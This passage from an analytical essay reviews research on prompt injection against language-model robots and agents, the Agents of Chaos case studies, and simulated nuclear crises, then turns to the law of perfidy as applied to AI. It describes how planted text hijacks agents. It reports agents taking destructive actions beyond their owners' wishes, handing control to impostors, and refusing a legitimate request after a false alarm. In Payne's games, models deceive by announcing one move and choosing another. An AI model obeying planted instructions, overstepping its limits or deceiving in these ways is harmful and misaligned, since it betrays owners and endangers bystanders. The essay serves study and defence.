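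It is possible, however. Ye and colleagues made such attacks succeed more often in simulation by adapting them to the states the robot actually reached. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes altered commands that still seem to ask for the intended task and name no other, yet lead the robot to complete a different task chosen by the attacker. An owner reading such a command would have little reason to suspect an attacker.

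### Planted instructions

Attackers can control agents that run on language models much more simply, with words. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a website, an email or a sign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such attacks particularly difficult to defend against because they arrive in content outside the control of the user or developer. The agent receives its owner's orders and the planted text through the same network and has no reliable way to separate them.

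*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) distinguishes most clearly between an agent failing at its task and an attacker controlling it. In the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini directed robots in a simulated kitchen. While a robot did a chore such as putting food in the fridge, planted text told it to do something harmful, either breaking a mug and an egg or shutting a knife in the microwave. The text reached the robot either in its task description or as something it had seen in the room. The table gives the results for a single robot.

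| Outcome | Own task | Planted goal | Share of 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | failed | achieved | 55% |
| Both completed | done | achieved | 12.5% |
| Injection resisted | done | failed | 7.5% |
| Denial of service | failed | failed | 25% |

In a quarter of the runs, the robot did neither what its owner wanted nor what the attacker wanted. The attack did not cause all of these failures, since the robot also failed in three of ten runs of the food chore without any planted text. But nine of the 20 failures came from one type of message, which falsely reported a fault in the fridge and told the robot to put the food elsewhere. The robot abandoned the chore and usually couldn't carry out the new instruction.

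Many of the hijacks were also incomplete. A fake emergency order made the robot drop its chore at once, but it broke only one of the two objects because it had not explored enough to find the other. In the knife task, text planted in the room got the robot through an average of only 15 percent of the four steps. A robot that stopped after the first step would be left holding a knife in the kitchen, an outcome neither the owner nor the attacker had asked for.

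The harm often continued after the attack ended. A fake contamination notice made the robot break the objects and then go back to work, but it could no longer finish the chore that involved the mug. In 19 of 20 runs of that chore, it broke the mug before trying to put it away.

The attack also spread from one robot to another. When two robots worked together and only the first one's observations contained the planted text, the second took part in the sabotage in all five runs. The first carried on almost normally, so anyone investigating the broken mug would probably have suspected the wrong robot's inputs. A single call to the language model chose both robots' actions in order, so the text was already in the model's context when it chose the second robot's actions. When only the second robot saw the text, the first never misbehaved.

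These are small samples from one older model, and the researchers typed the text directly into the robot's observations instead of having a camera read it, so the rates are upper limits for this set-up. Real signs can work too, though less predictably. In *CHAI* (2025), a driving agent running on GPT-4o correctly ignored a sign telling it to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed the same words after a slight change to the sign's colours. The study also describes a hypothetical police drone that is shown a sign while looking for a getaway car. The drone might give up, land in a hostile area, follow the wrong car or restart in mid-air and fall, and only some of these outcomes would help the person holding the sign.

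### Ignoring signs altogether

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested 20 planted messages, and defences against them, on a robot that sorted objects. Telling the model to distrust such messages was 75 to 100 percent effective, depending on the model, and a second check of its plan was 85 to 100 percent effective. Masking all text in the image stopped every attack.

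But some signs are true, and a robot can ignore them. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers asked a robot arm running on GPT-4o to put a toy rabbit in a box. A handwritten note warned that the paint was wet, but the robot moved the toy anyway. In another test, an artwork containing the words "stop look around" led the robot to raise a safety alert and refuse a legitimate request. Masking text would have prevented the false alarm but guaranteed that the robot missed the warning, leaving it with the same problem as the pilots who learn to disbelieve their terrain alarms. The researchers' filter got both cases right, though two demonstrations are not much evidence.

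### Newer models

The newest results are contradictory. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists earlier attacks on agents that operate a computer, with success rates as high as 98 percent on GPT-4o. It then reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though a true success rate of up to about 2 percent would be compatible with that result. The only hand-written attacks that worked did so on older models, in 6 to 7 percent of cases, and they only persuaded the agent to stop working. Again, it seems easier to make an agent fail than to control it.

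In the public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 4.82 percent of attempts succeeded against agents using software tools, 3.13 percent against agents operating a computer and 2.51 percent against coding agents. The best models had lower rates. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 2.51 percent chance and the attempts are independent, 28 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. Automated attackers also learn from their failures. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes groups of agents that searched for attacks and shared notes, and concludes that even the most robust models remain vulnerable.

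AI agents that control robots seem to fare worse. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had three recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, control a simulated robot arm by writing code. The models followed planted instructions in 82 to 91 percent of cases and never refused or asked for confirmation. In one case, an email falsely claimed that a joint could turn only 40 degrees, and the agent cut the limit in the robot's settings from 320 degrees to 40, which would have restricted the arm in every later session. In another, an email asked the robot to press Enter on a keyboard while the screen was offering to install malicious software. The robot pressed the key, which bypassed the confirmation the agent would have needed to do the same thing in software.

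The rates are consistent with a set of only 11 cases, so a single case would change them by nine percentage points. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a real robot arm, but none involved planted text. Despite the small sample, the gap between these results and the 140 failed attacks is too large to be chance. The planted emails may have been harder to recognise as attacks, since a wrong joint limit looks like routine information, and developers have probably done more to protect agents in web browsers than agents that control robot arms.

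Even without an attacker, the agents caused harm in 71 to 100 percent of cases when the user made an innocent request that was dangerous in the particular scene, such as wiping an exposed memory module with a damp cloth. An observer who saw the damage could easily mistake it for sabotage.

### Disproportionate responses

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the richest source on agents' destructive behaviour outside a simulator. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead six agents that had their own email accounts, chat channels, memory files and control of a computer. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The study describes individual cases and gives no failure rates.

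In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it and twice approved a reset, it reset its whole email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner lost the agent's email access and had to reinstall it, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

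Other researchers gained nearly full control. One changed his display name to the owner's. In the original chat, the agent noticed that his account number had not changed and refused to obey. In a new private chat, however, it accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory and settings files and handed over administrative access. Another persuaded the agent to follow a shared rulebook that he could edit, then added invented holidays with special rules. On one of them, the agent emailed a second agent to try to shut it down. The first agent also removed people from the chat server because the rulebook listed them as banned.

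In the case closest to a false alarm, a researcher posing as the agent's owner reported an emergency, saying that a named man was trying to harm people. She told the agent to spread the news as widely as possible, and within minutes it had emailed the accusation to its contacts. The agent did what she asked, so she controlled it, but a real impostor could not have taken the accusation back from everyone who had read it.

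Some attacks failed. One agent decoded a hidden message meant to spread from agent to agent, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused to pass it on. It also ignored instructions written in a picture and more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. The owner of two agents also overreacted, panicking and shutting one down because he thought they were stuck in an endless conversation. A user had actually been prompting them every few messages.

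The email reset began with a stranger's request. After the agent described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an unrelated agent put the first agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. This is a single anecdote, and the accusation had no known consequences.

### Has anyone measured escalation?

No published experiment seems to have measured escalation between two parties after an attack on one party's perception. The studies above count failed tasks, completed attacks and broken objects. None lets a second party retaliate and records whether it does.

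Two studies come close to answering this question. In one of them, *Steering cooperation* (Takemoto, 2024), small changes to the links in a social network pushed simulated players towards cooperation or betrayal. But the changes altered who played with whom, and none of the players saw false information.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a language-model agent and an opponent each chose how much to produce, and each unit earned less as their total output rose. Their joint profit was highest when each produced 3.75. The researchers set the opponent's output to 5.625 for one round, and the agent raised its own to 5. When the opponent then cut its output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. The researchers call this retaliation followed by forgiveness. But producing about 4.7 would have maximized the agent's own profit in the round when it raised its output, so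 only a small part of the increase was punishment.

The opponent really had increased its output, and the agent saw the increase correctly. An attack on perception would show the agent 5.625 when the opponent had produced 3.75. The agent would then raise its own output and provoke an opponent that had done nothing. Suppose both always answer a rise with one two-thirds as large, as the agent did here (1.25 for 1.875). The false reading leads to real rises of 1.25, 0.83 and 0.56, and the escalation dies out. If each instead answers with a rise 1.2 times as large, the rises are 2.25, 2.7 and 3.24, and they keep growing.

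Researchers could run this test with existing tools by falsifying one observation, letting both agents respond freely, and then repeating the game without the false observation. The result would show whether the agents calm down or escalate in that game. It would be weaker evidence about armed agents, because their first mistaken response may kill someone.

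## Do language models deceive in simulated crises, and does it lead to escalation?

Language models have also misled each other in simulated nuclear crises, without any outside attacker. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash took turns playing the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

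### The rules

One power, Alpha, had more warheads and better technology. The other, Beta, had a larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced its own move and then privately chose one, which could be different. It chose from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne numbered these from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only descriptions. Both sides moved at once, and the more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A lead of five points won the game. The forecasts record what each side expected before it acted.

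The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear move, even just a nuclear alert, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the affected model learned that this was an accident. The models made so many nuclear moves that accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that a move had been unintended, although Payne's prompts raised the possibility. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival probably now thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression.

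A model saw its rival's announcement only on the next turn, alongside the move the rival had actually made. A false announcement therefore could not hide that move and could only affect what the other model expected later. This makes the simulation a poor test of lasting deceptions, such as a line of plywood tanks.

### How often the models kept their word

Payne counted a move as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other.

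| Model | Matched | More aggressive than announced | Less aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude was more honest when the stakes were lower. Its moves below 200, which include anything up to deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward, matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70 percent of its moves were more aggressive than announced, and above 500, 60 percent were. Payne thinks Claude built up trust to exploit it. His summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), quotes Claude's private reasoning that a rival probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

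The scoring makes this contrast look sharper than it was. All the conventional moves lie between 3 and 100, so a model that announced artillery exchanges (60) and then launched an all-out conventional war (100) still counts as matching its announcement. Neighboring nuclear moves are at least 50 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Payne also grouped Claude's moves by how aggressive they were, and a very aggressive move will tend to exceed its announcement because there are few higher moves to announce.

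Accidents may also explain some of the overshooting. In at least one game, Payne's record of signals and actions lists the move as altered by the accident, not the one the model chose. If he calculated his match rates from these altered moves, accidents could explain up to 46 of the roughly 105 moves that were more aggressive than announced.

Even so, the models did deceive. Payne's models announced a move and chose one within the same turn, before anything new had happened, so when the two differed, a sincere change of mind is a much less likely explanation than in the sustainability game. Payne did not tell them to lie, though asking for a public announcement and a separate private choice suggests the idea.

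### One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini

In the Regime Survival scenario, each side read that its rival was trying to overthrow its government and that defeat would mean prison or execution for its leaders. In one game, which had a limit of 20 turns, GPT-5.2 led Alpha and Gemini led Beta. By turn 8, Gemini was writing that the fighting had crossed the nuclear threshold. On turn 13, GPT-5.2 noted that its conventional forces were in poor shape and that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations.

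On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat against Gemini's forces but launched only a conventional offensive. Gemini then pointed to GPT-5.2's pattern of "say-do" gaps, judged that it was bluffing, and forecast an all-out conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. According to Payne's main text, it did choose that campaign, but an accident turned it into an attack on Gemini's capital and population centres, which ended the game.

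Payne presents this as a model using its reputation for restraint to take its rival by surprise, though he allows that it may not have been deliberate. The evidence for a planned trap is weak. GPT-5.2's last announcement was honest, although Gemini could not see it in time. In the reasoning Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind on territory with one turn left and expected Gemini to widen its own nuclear strikes. It did not mention exploiting Gemini's expectations. Gemini was misled mainly by an earlier threat that GPT-5.2 had not carried out, which is the cry-wolf effect.

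The same pair played a similar game in the First Strike scenario. On turn 5, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose Final Nuclear Warning, roughly as Gemini had forecast. That move prepares a strike without launching one, but an accident again turned it into all-out war.

### Did GPT-5.2 choose all-out war?

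In several footnotes, Payne contradicts his main text by writing that GPT-5.2 itself chose all-out war in these two games. The main text is much more likely to be right. The accident rule allows a jump of one to three steps. All-out war is three steps above the tactical campaign and one step above the Final Nuclear Warning, so an accident could have produced the result in each game.

GPT-5.2's reasoning on turn 19 also fits the lesser move. The model described multiple tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which closely matches the description of the tactical campaign and is the opposite of an attack on cities. The paper seems to contain other remnants of an earlier version. For example, it gives 12 comeback victories as 35 percent of games, which would mean about 34 games, but a table gives 8 out of 21. The footnotes may also be remnants, or they may record the move after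 the accident. In his summary, Payne writes that strategic nuclear war happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice". The turn-by-turn results he put online should confirm this.

Gemini made the only deliberate choice. The two accidents are weak evidence of how often real wars start by accident, because Payne set the odds of an accident himself.

### Nuclear weapons in almost every game

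Payne's paper reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. King's College London, Payne's university, announced that the models threatened nuclear strikes in that share of games, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that they used nuclear weapons.

That figure is probably a little too high, because Payne appears to count every move numbered 450 or above as nuclear use, and two of those moves only threaten a strategic strike. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these happened in three separate games in which nobody used one later, the true figure would be 17 games, or 81 percent. By his count, Claude reached 450 or above in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. After a move at that level, the rival backed down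 in only 4 of the 28 cases where the game continued.

Eight of the 30 available moves were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest move they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 45 of their choices (6.9 percent).

The rules can explain much of this. A side that made a concession while its rival attacked would lose territory, and the scoring gave no credit for peace. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. The alliance scenario warned that backing down would set off a wave of defections, the Regime Survival text said that "all options must be considered", and the First Strike text said that success required decisive nuclear action.

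### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak move rose from 175 to 900. If the six wins had been spread at random over the 12 games, they would all have been in deadline games only about 3 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario text. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models also read that their survival was at stake.

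Even the games without a deadline had a limit of 40 turns, and the models knew it. On turn 40 of one such game, when a good reputation could no longer help it, Claude announced that it would deploy tactical weapons forward and then threatened to attack its rival's major cities, a gap of 675 points.

### Did the deception cause the escalation?

Honesty was not linked to restraint in these games. GPT-5.2 kept its word most often but escalated to very high levels under a deadline. Two copies of Claude, which mostly believed each other, turned to nuclear moves on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of Gemini, which mostly did not believe each other, turned to nuclear moves on turn 1 and finished on turn 9. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear alert. Three games are too few to establish a rule, but nothing in them suggests that trust prevented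 escalation.

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival backed down on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made only 34. Rivals still backed down about as often for GPT-5.2 (27 percent) as for Claude (29 percent), which suggests that GPT-5.2's empty threats did not ruin its credibility. However, Payne does not report how often rivals backed down when nobody had threatened them, so it is not clear that the threats had any effect.

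The best evidence that deception led to escalation is Gemini's deliberate all-out attack on turn 4 of a First Strike game. GPT-5.2 had announced a Final Nuclear Warning three turns in a row while making smaller nuclear moves. Gemini concluded that the warnings were cover for final preparations for a real strike, so it struck first. It looks like Gemini took a bluff seriously but reacted in the wrong way. In other games Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's threats, so the same habit of making empty threats led to opposite mistakes.

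But Gemini had already read in the scenario that its rival was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that the chance to pre-empt it was "closing rapidly", a point it repeated in its reasoning. It might well have attacked even without GPT-5.2's false warnings. Still, the scenario did not make an attack inevitable. Claude, playing the same scenario against Gemini, doubted the intelligence, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won.

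Deception may also have made accidents more dangerous. When a frequent deceiver overshoots, meaning it goes further than it announced, its rival is usually right to assume the move was deliberate, although Payne criticises the models for treating accidents this way. Suppose accidents affect 10 percent of a model's nuclear moves, and the model deliberately overshoots in 60 percent of the rest. Out of 100 moves, 10 will overshoot by accident and 54 on purpose, so only 16 percent of overshoots are accidental. If the model deliberately overshoots in only 10 percent of the rest, 53 percent are accidental. A side with a record of honesty would therefore have a much better chance of convincing its rival that an overshoot was accidental.

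Judged by the four checks, the models at least sometimes intended to create false beliefs, and their rivals sometimes formed them. Payne's experiment cannot show that these beliefs drove the escalation, because he ran no games in which the announcements were absent or had to be true. Adding such games would be easy, and comparing them with the originals would directly show whether the beliefs mattered. For now, the deadlines, scenario texts and scoring explain more of the escalation than the lying does.

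### Other models and other rules

Payne ran only 21 games, and newer models have replaced the three he tested. Earlier work suggests his results are not limited to those three. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models. Some of them deceived without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

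Whether models escalate also depends on the set-up. After Payne's study, the online defence magazine War on the Rocks published an experiment in which models playing two rival states found ways out of a crisis. They did so again after the researchers gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. In an earlier essay for the magazine, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed such escalation on training text that concentrates on coercion. That may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because changing Red's goal was enough to change the outcome.

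Wording and language also affect how models respond. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game over an invented resource, in which only one side had nuclear weapons and could win by launching them. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A model's behaviour in one simulated crisis is therefore a weak guide to its behaviour in another, let alone in a real one.

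Payne had no human players, so his results can't show whether people would have launched as readily under his rules. People who know that a one-sided nuclear attack wins the game, and that nobody will die, might launch too. In an earlier study that Payne cites, national-security experts and language models separately played the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive and more easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario. That scenario offered no nuclear options, so the study doesn't provide a human baseline for Payne's nuclear figures.

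The concern about automation is older than language models. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, cites a 2021 study that found wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. This is a correlation, and the games may also have differed in other ways, including what their designers wanted to test.

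## Which deceptions does the law of war forbid, and do the rules reach AI agents?

The law of war forbids some deceptions, mainly those that exploit the protection it gives to civilians, the wounded and soldiers who surrender. Announcing one attack and making another, as the models in Payne's simulation did, is normally lawful, and so are plywood tanks, false radio traffic and most of the other tricks described so far.

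The main modern text is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States and Israel have not. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to trust that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that trust. Examples are pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a white flag, pretending to be wounded or sick, pretending to be a civilian, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or of a country outside the war. The article expressly allows ruses, which mislead the enemy without appealing to legal protection, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

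The table sets Article 37 beside three rules that overlap with it.

| Rule | What it forbids | Must someone be hurt or captured? |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Regulations (1907), Article 23(b) | Killing or wounding enemies "treacherously" | Yes |
| Protocol I, Article 37 | Killing, injuring or capturing enemies by perfidy | Yes |
| Protocol I, Article 38 | Misusing the red cross, the white flag and other protective signs and signals | No |
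| Protocol I, Article 39 | Using neutral flags or uniforms, or using the enemy's in attacks or to help military operations | No |

A commander who waves a white flag only to gain time breaks Article 38 but not Article 37, as Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, points out in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*. A deception that abuses legal protection without hurting anyone or misusing a sign may break neither, and some lawyers call this "permissible perfidy". Colombia came close to it in 2008, when soldiers posing as staff of an invented humanitarian organisation flew hostages away from rebels in a white helicopter. Nobody died, but the soldiers captured two rebels, and one rescuer wore a red cross, for which Colombia's president later apologised.

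### Where states and lawyers disagree

Customary law is the set of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty, and it binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States accepts that customary law forbids killing or wounding by perfidy, but not that it forbids capture by perfidy. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the ban covers all three. *Deception*, a chapter of the Red Cross's study of customary law, finds that ruses are lawful in civil wars as well as wars between states, as long as they break no other rule.

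The ban on perfidy is less settled in civil wars than in international ones. The treaty provisions for civil wars do not mention it, according to *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015). However, the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes treacherous killing a crime in both international and civil wars. Case Matrix Network, a legal reference site, cites a 1972 ruling by Nigeria's Supreme Court that rebels must not pretend to be civilians while carrying out military operations.

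Lawyers also disagree about failed attempts. Article 37 does not mention them, but the Red Cross's commentary includes them in the ban, and *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues for punishing them. One good reason is that soldiers who see through a false surrender will distrust the next surrender just as much as soldiers who fell for it.

The rules for ships are looser. A warship may fly a false flag, even a neutral one, if it switches to its own before opening fire. It may not imitate a hospital ship or a liner carrying civilians, or attack after sending a false distress call. In 1941 the German raider *Kormoran*, disguised as a Dutch merchant ship, let the Australian cruiser *Sydney* come close and then sank it, killing all 645 men aboard. For decades some Australians argued that only perfidy could explain why the cruiser had come so near, but an official inquiry in 2009 found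 no evidence for any of their theories, according to Henderson and colleagues.

In a war between states, a military aircraft may attack only if it carries visible marks of its nationality and military character.

### The disguised aircraft of September 2025

Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of an online guide to international law, breaks perfidy into four elements, all of which must be present:

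1. The deception concerns a protection that the law of war itself provides.
2. It invites the enemy's confidence in that protection.
3. The deceiver means to betray that confidence.
4. Someone dies or is injured as a result (or, on the Red Cross's view, captured).

A recent dispute mainly concerns the third. On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs, and killed all 11 people aboard. In January 2026 The New York Times reported that the attacking aircraft looked civilian. According to Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*, it had no military markings and carried its weapons inside the fuselage, although its transponder identified it as military. It flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it, and the boat turned back towards Venezuela.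 After the first strike, two survivors appeared to wave at the aircraft before a second strike killed them.

The administration claims to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels. It called the strike "fully consistent with the law of armed conflict", according to The New Republic's *Trump and Hegseth Face New War Crime Allegation Over Drug Boat Strikes*, and the Pentagon said it reviews every aircraft for compliance with that law. But the Pentagon's manual gives "feigning civilian status and then attacking" as an example of perfidy, AP reported. Steven Lepper, a retired general and formerly one of the Air Force's most senior lawyers, told Savage and colleagues that the attack was a war crime if the disguise had tricked the people on the boat into not fleeing or surrendering. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) treats the killings as extrajudicial executions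 in any case, and as perfidy if one accepts the administration's claim of armed conflict.

An analysis in Just Security agrees that the killings were unlawful but rejects the charge of perfidy, arguing that the law of war did not apply because there was no armed conflict. Even if it had applied, the analysis argues, American forces probably did not intend to deceive anyone, because they could strike such boats at will and had little to gain from a disguise. They may also have been aiming at the boat and the drugs rather than the people aboard, and the rule arguably covers only attacks meant to kill or wound people.

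The argument about intent is fairly strong. ABC News' *Painted plane used in 1st military strike in Caribbean* (2026) reports that the aircraft came from a disguised fleet normally used for surveillance, so the planners may have used a plane that was already available. The argument about the target is weaker, because the administration called the people on the boats combatants, and the second strike hit a wreck with two men on it. Just Security also raises a simpler objection. If the rule on markings applies to conflicts with armed groups, which is unsettled, an unmarked aircraft could not lawfully attack, whatever its crew intended.

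The military has since switched to recognisable military aircraft. By 12 May 2026 the campaign had destroyed 58 vessels and killed at least 182 people (Air Force Times, *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military’s strikes on alleged drug boats*, 2026). The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing how the military chose its targets, but Newsday (2026) reports that the review will not examine whether the strikes were legal. In August a Pentagon report counted no civilians among the dead, which one government official called a "joke" (Turse, *Total Whitewash*, 2026).

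Several experts told The New York Times that the military transponder signal did not help the Pentagon's case, because the people on the boat probably could not receive it. The signal was accurate, but it reached only machines. Many newer deceptions also target only machines, but with false information.

### Four forged signals

An attacker whose drone broadcasts an airliner's transponder code is falsely claiming the legal protection given to civilian aircraft. If an air-defence officer holds fire because of the code and the drone kills his crew, the attack is perfidious. If the drone only destroys an empty radar station, Article 37 does not apply, though the officer's trust in the next airliner's code will fall just as much. Using a forged medical code is unlawful even if nobody is hurt, because Article 38 covers the radar signals that the Protocol provides for identifying medical aircraft.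 Spoofing a drone's satellite navigation is normally a ruse, since giving a false position does not involve a claim to legal protection.

The custom on false flags probably allows a warship to broadcast a merchant ship's identity, as long as it drops the disguise before opening fire. This assumes that a radio identity counts as a flag. Broadcasting a hospital ship's identity would break the law. The forged tracks of HMS *Defender* in 2021 did not show it as a protected ship, and Britain and Russia were not at war.

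A fake surrender is a clear case of perfidy, even when the offer is made by e-mail. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, gives the example of a unit that e-mails an offer to surrender at a certain place and then ambushes the soldiers sent to accept it. The ambush is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the e-mail, because the e-mail deceived whoever sent them. The manual's experts disagreed on whether sending an e-mail from a forged Red Cross address would misuse the Red Cross emblem.

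The hardest case is a pattern painted on a tank that looks like ordinary camouflage to people but makes a classification program label the tank an ambulance. The Asser Institute's *Is wearing sunglasses an attack?* describes a similar pattern on a turtle that researchers 3D-printed in 2017, which Google's image classifier identified as a rifle with about 90 percent certainty. A pattern that made the tank look like a haystack would be lawful camouflage, but ambulances are a protected category. If the program passes the label to an officer who then holds fire, the tank's crew have deceived a person and commit perfidy by killing him. If the program holds fire by itself, no person has believed that the tank is an ambulance, so it is harder to say whether the crew commit perfidy.

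### Can a machine have confidence?

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports a disagreement among its experts over a similar case, in which an attacker kills an enemy official by sending his pacemaker a malicious update that it accepts as genuine. Most thought this was perfidy, but the others objected that confidence "presupposes human involvement".

Price sides with the minority. Article 37 concerns an adversary who can be killed, injured or captured, and he takes that to mean people, not equipment. The Rome Statute's list of the elements of each crime and the American rules for military commissions both require the deceiver to have invited the confidence of "one or more persons". He also thinks a wider rule would be unworkable, because most computer networks are civilian and malware has to look like ordinary civilian code to stay hidden. The law already lets soldiers use passwords stolen from an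 enemy, since armies are expected to guard their own systems.

Price thinks the strongest objection is that the attack is perfidy if the official has to tap a button on his phone to accept the pacemaker update, but lawful if the pacemaker accepts it automatically, even though the official dies either way. Price answers that the wrong lies in the deception. Killing an official who is a lawful target, without deceiving anyone, does not make people's messages to each other less believable.

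The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the legal scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, takes the opposite view. In its hypothetical case, a convoy of unmanned vehicles broadcasts humanitarian codes. An enemy program classifies the convoy as medical, a second program withholds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that a machine relies on a signal, in the legal sense, if the signal makes it act as the law requires. On this reading, Article 37 already covers the convoy's deception.

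Velenczei seems to have changed her mind, or at least her emphasis. Ten months earlier, in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, Velenczei (2025) judged an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense "highly limited, if not impossible" under current understandings, because such a system has no beliefs. She did note a growing debate about whether the law should treat a machine's decisions as a form of belief.

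The pacemaker is a poor analogy for the convoy. It accepted the update because the update seemed to come from the manufacturer, which had nothing to do with the law of war. A weapon programmed to spare ambulances does so because its owners obey that law. They trusted the sign when they programmed the weapon, and the convoy betrays that trust. Article 37 can therefore still cover the convoy even if, as Price argues, perfidy requires human confidence.

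Convicting someone would be harder. The wording about "persons" favours the defence, and the Rome Statute requires judges to read crimes narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the accused. So a state could break the treaty with a trick for which no court could punish its officers. Price would instead extend the rule on emblems to images designed to look like an emblem to a machine. That rule would be clearer and would apply even if nobody died, but states would have to agree to it.

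### Whose intent counts?

Article 37 requires an intent to betray, and nobody has shown that a program can have intent in the legal sense. White, Kwik and Velenczei look for that intent in the people who design, deploy or direct the program. They leave open what happens when a program produces a deception that nobody planned.

An AI agent could easily learn a forbidden deception that no one intended, since language models playing Among Us lied without instructions to do so. Suppose an army trains drones by trial and error to survive enemy fire, and lets them choose what to transmit. One happens to broadcast a medical code, survives, and is rewarded, and soon they all do it. If they then kill people in their first battle, no one has intended perfidy. If their operators read the logs and send them out again, a court could reasonably infer intent, because the operators knew what the drones were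 doing. The law has no settled answer for the case in between, where a commander should have foreseen the problem but didn't look, and this gives armies a reason not to look.

Article 38 may partly close this gap. Its ban on misusing medical signals does not depend on an intent to betray, so a state might be responsible for false codes sent by its drones, whether a person or the AI devised them.

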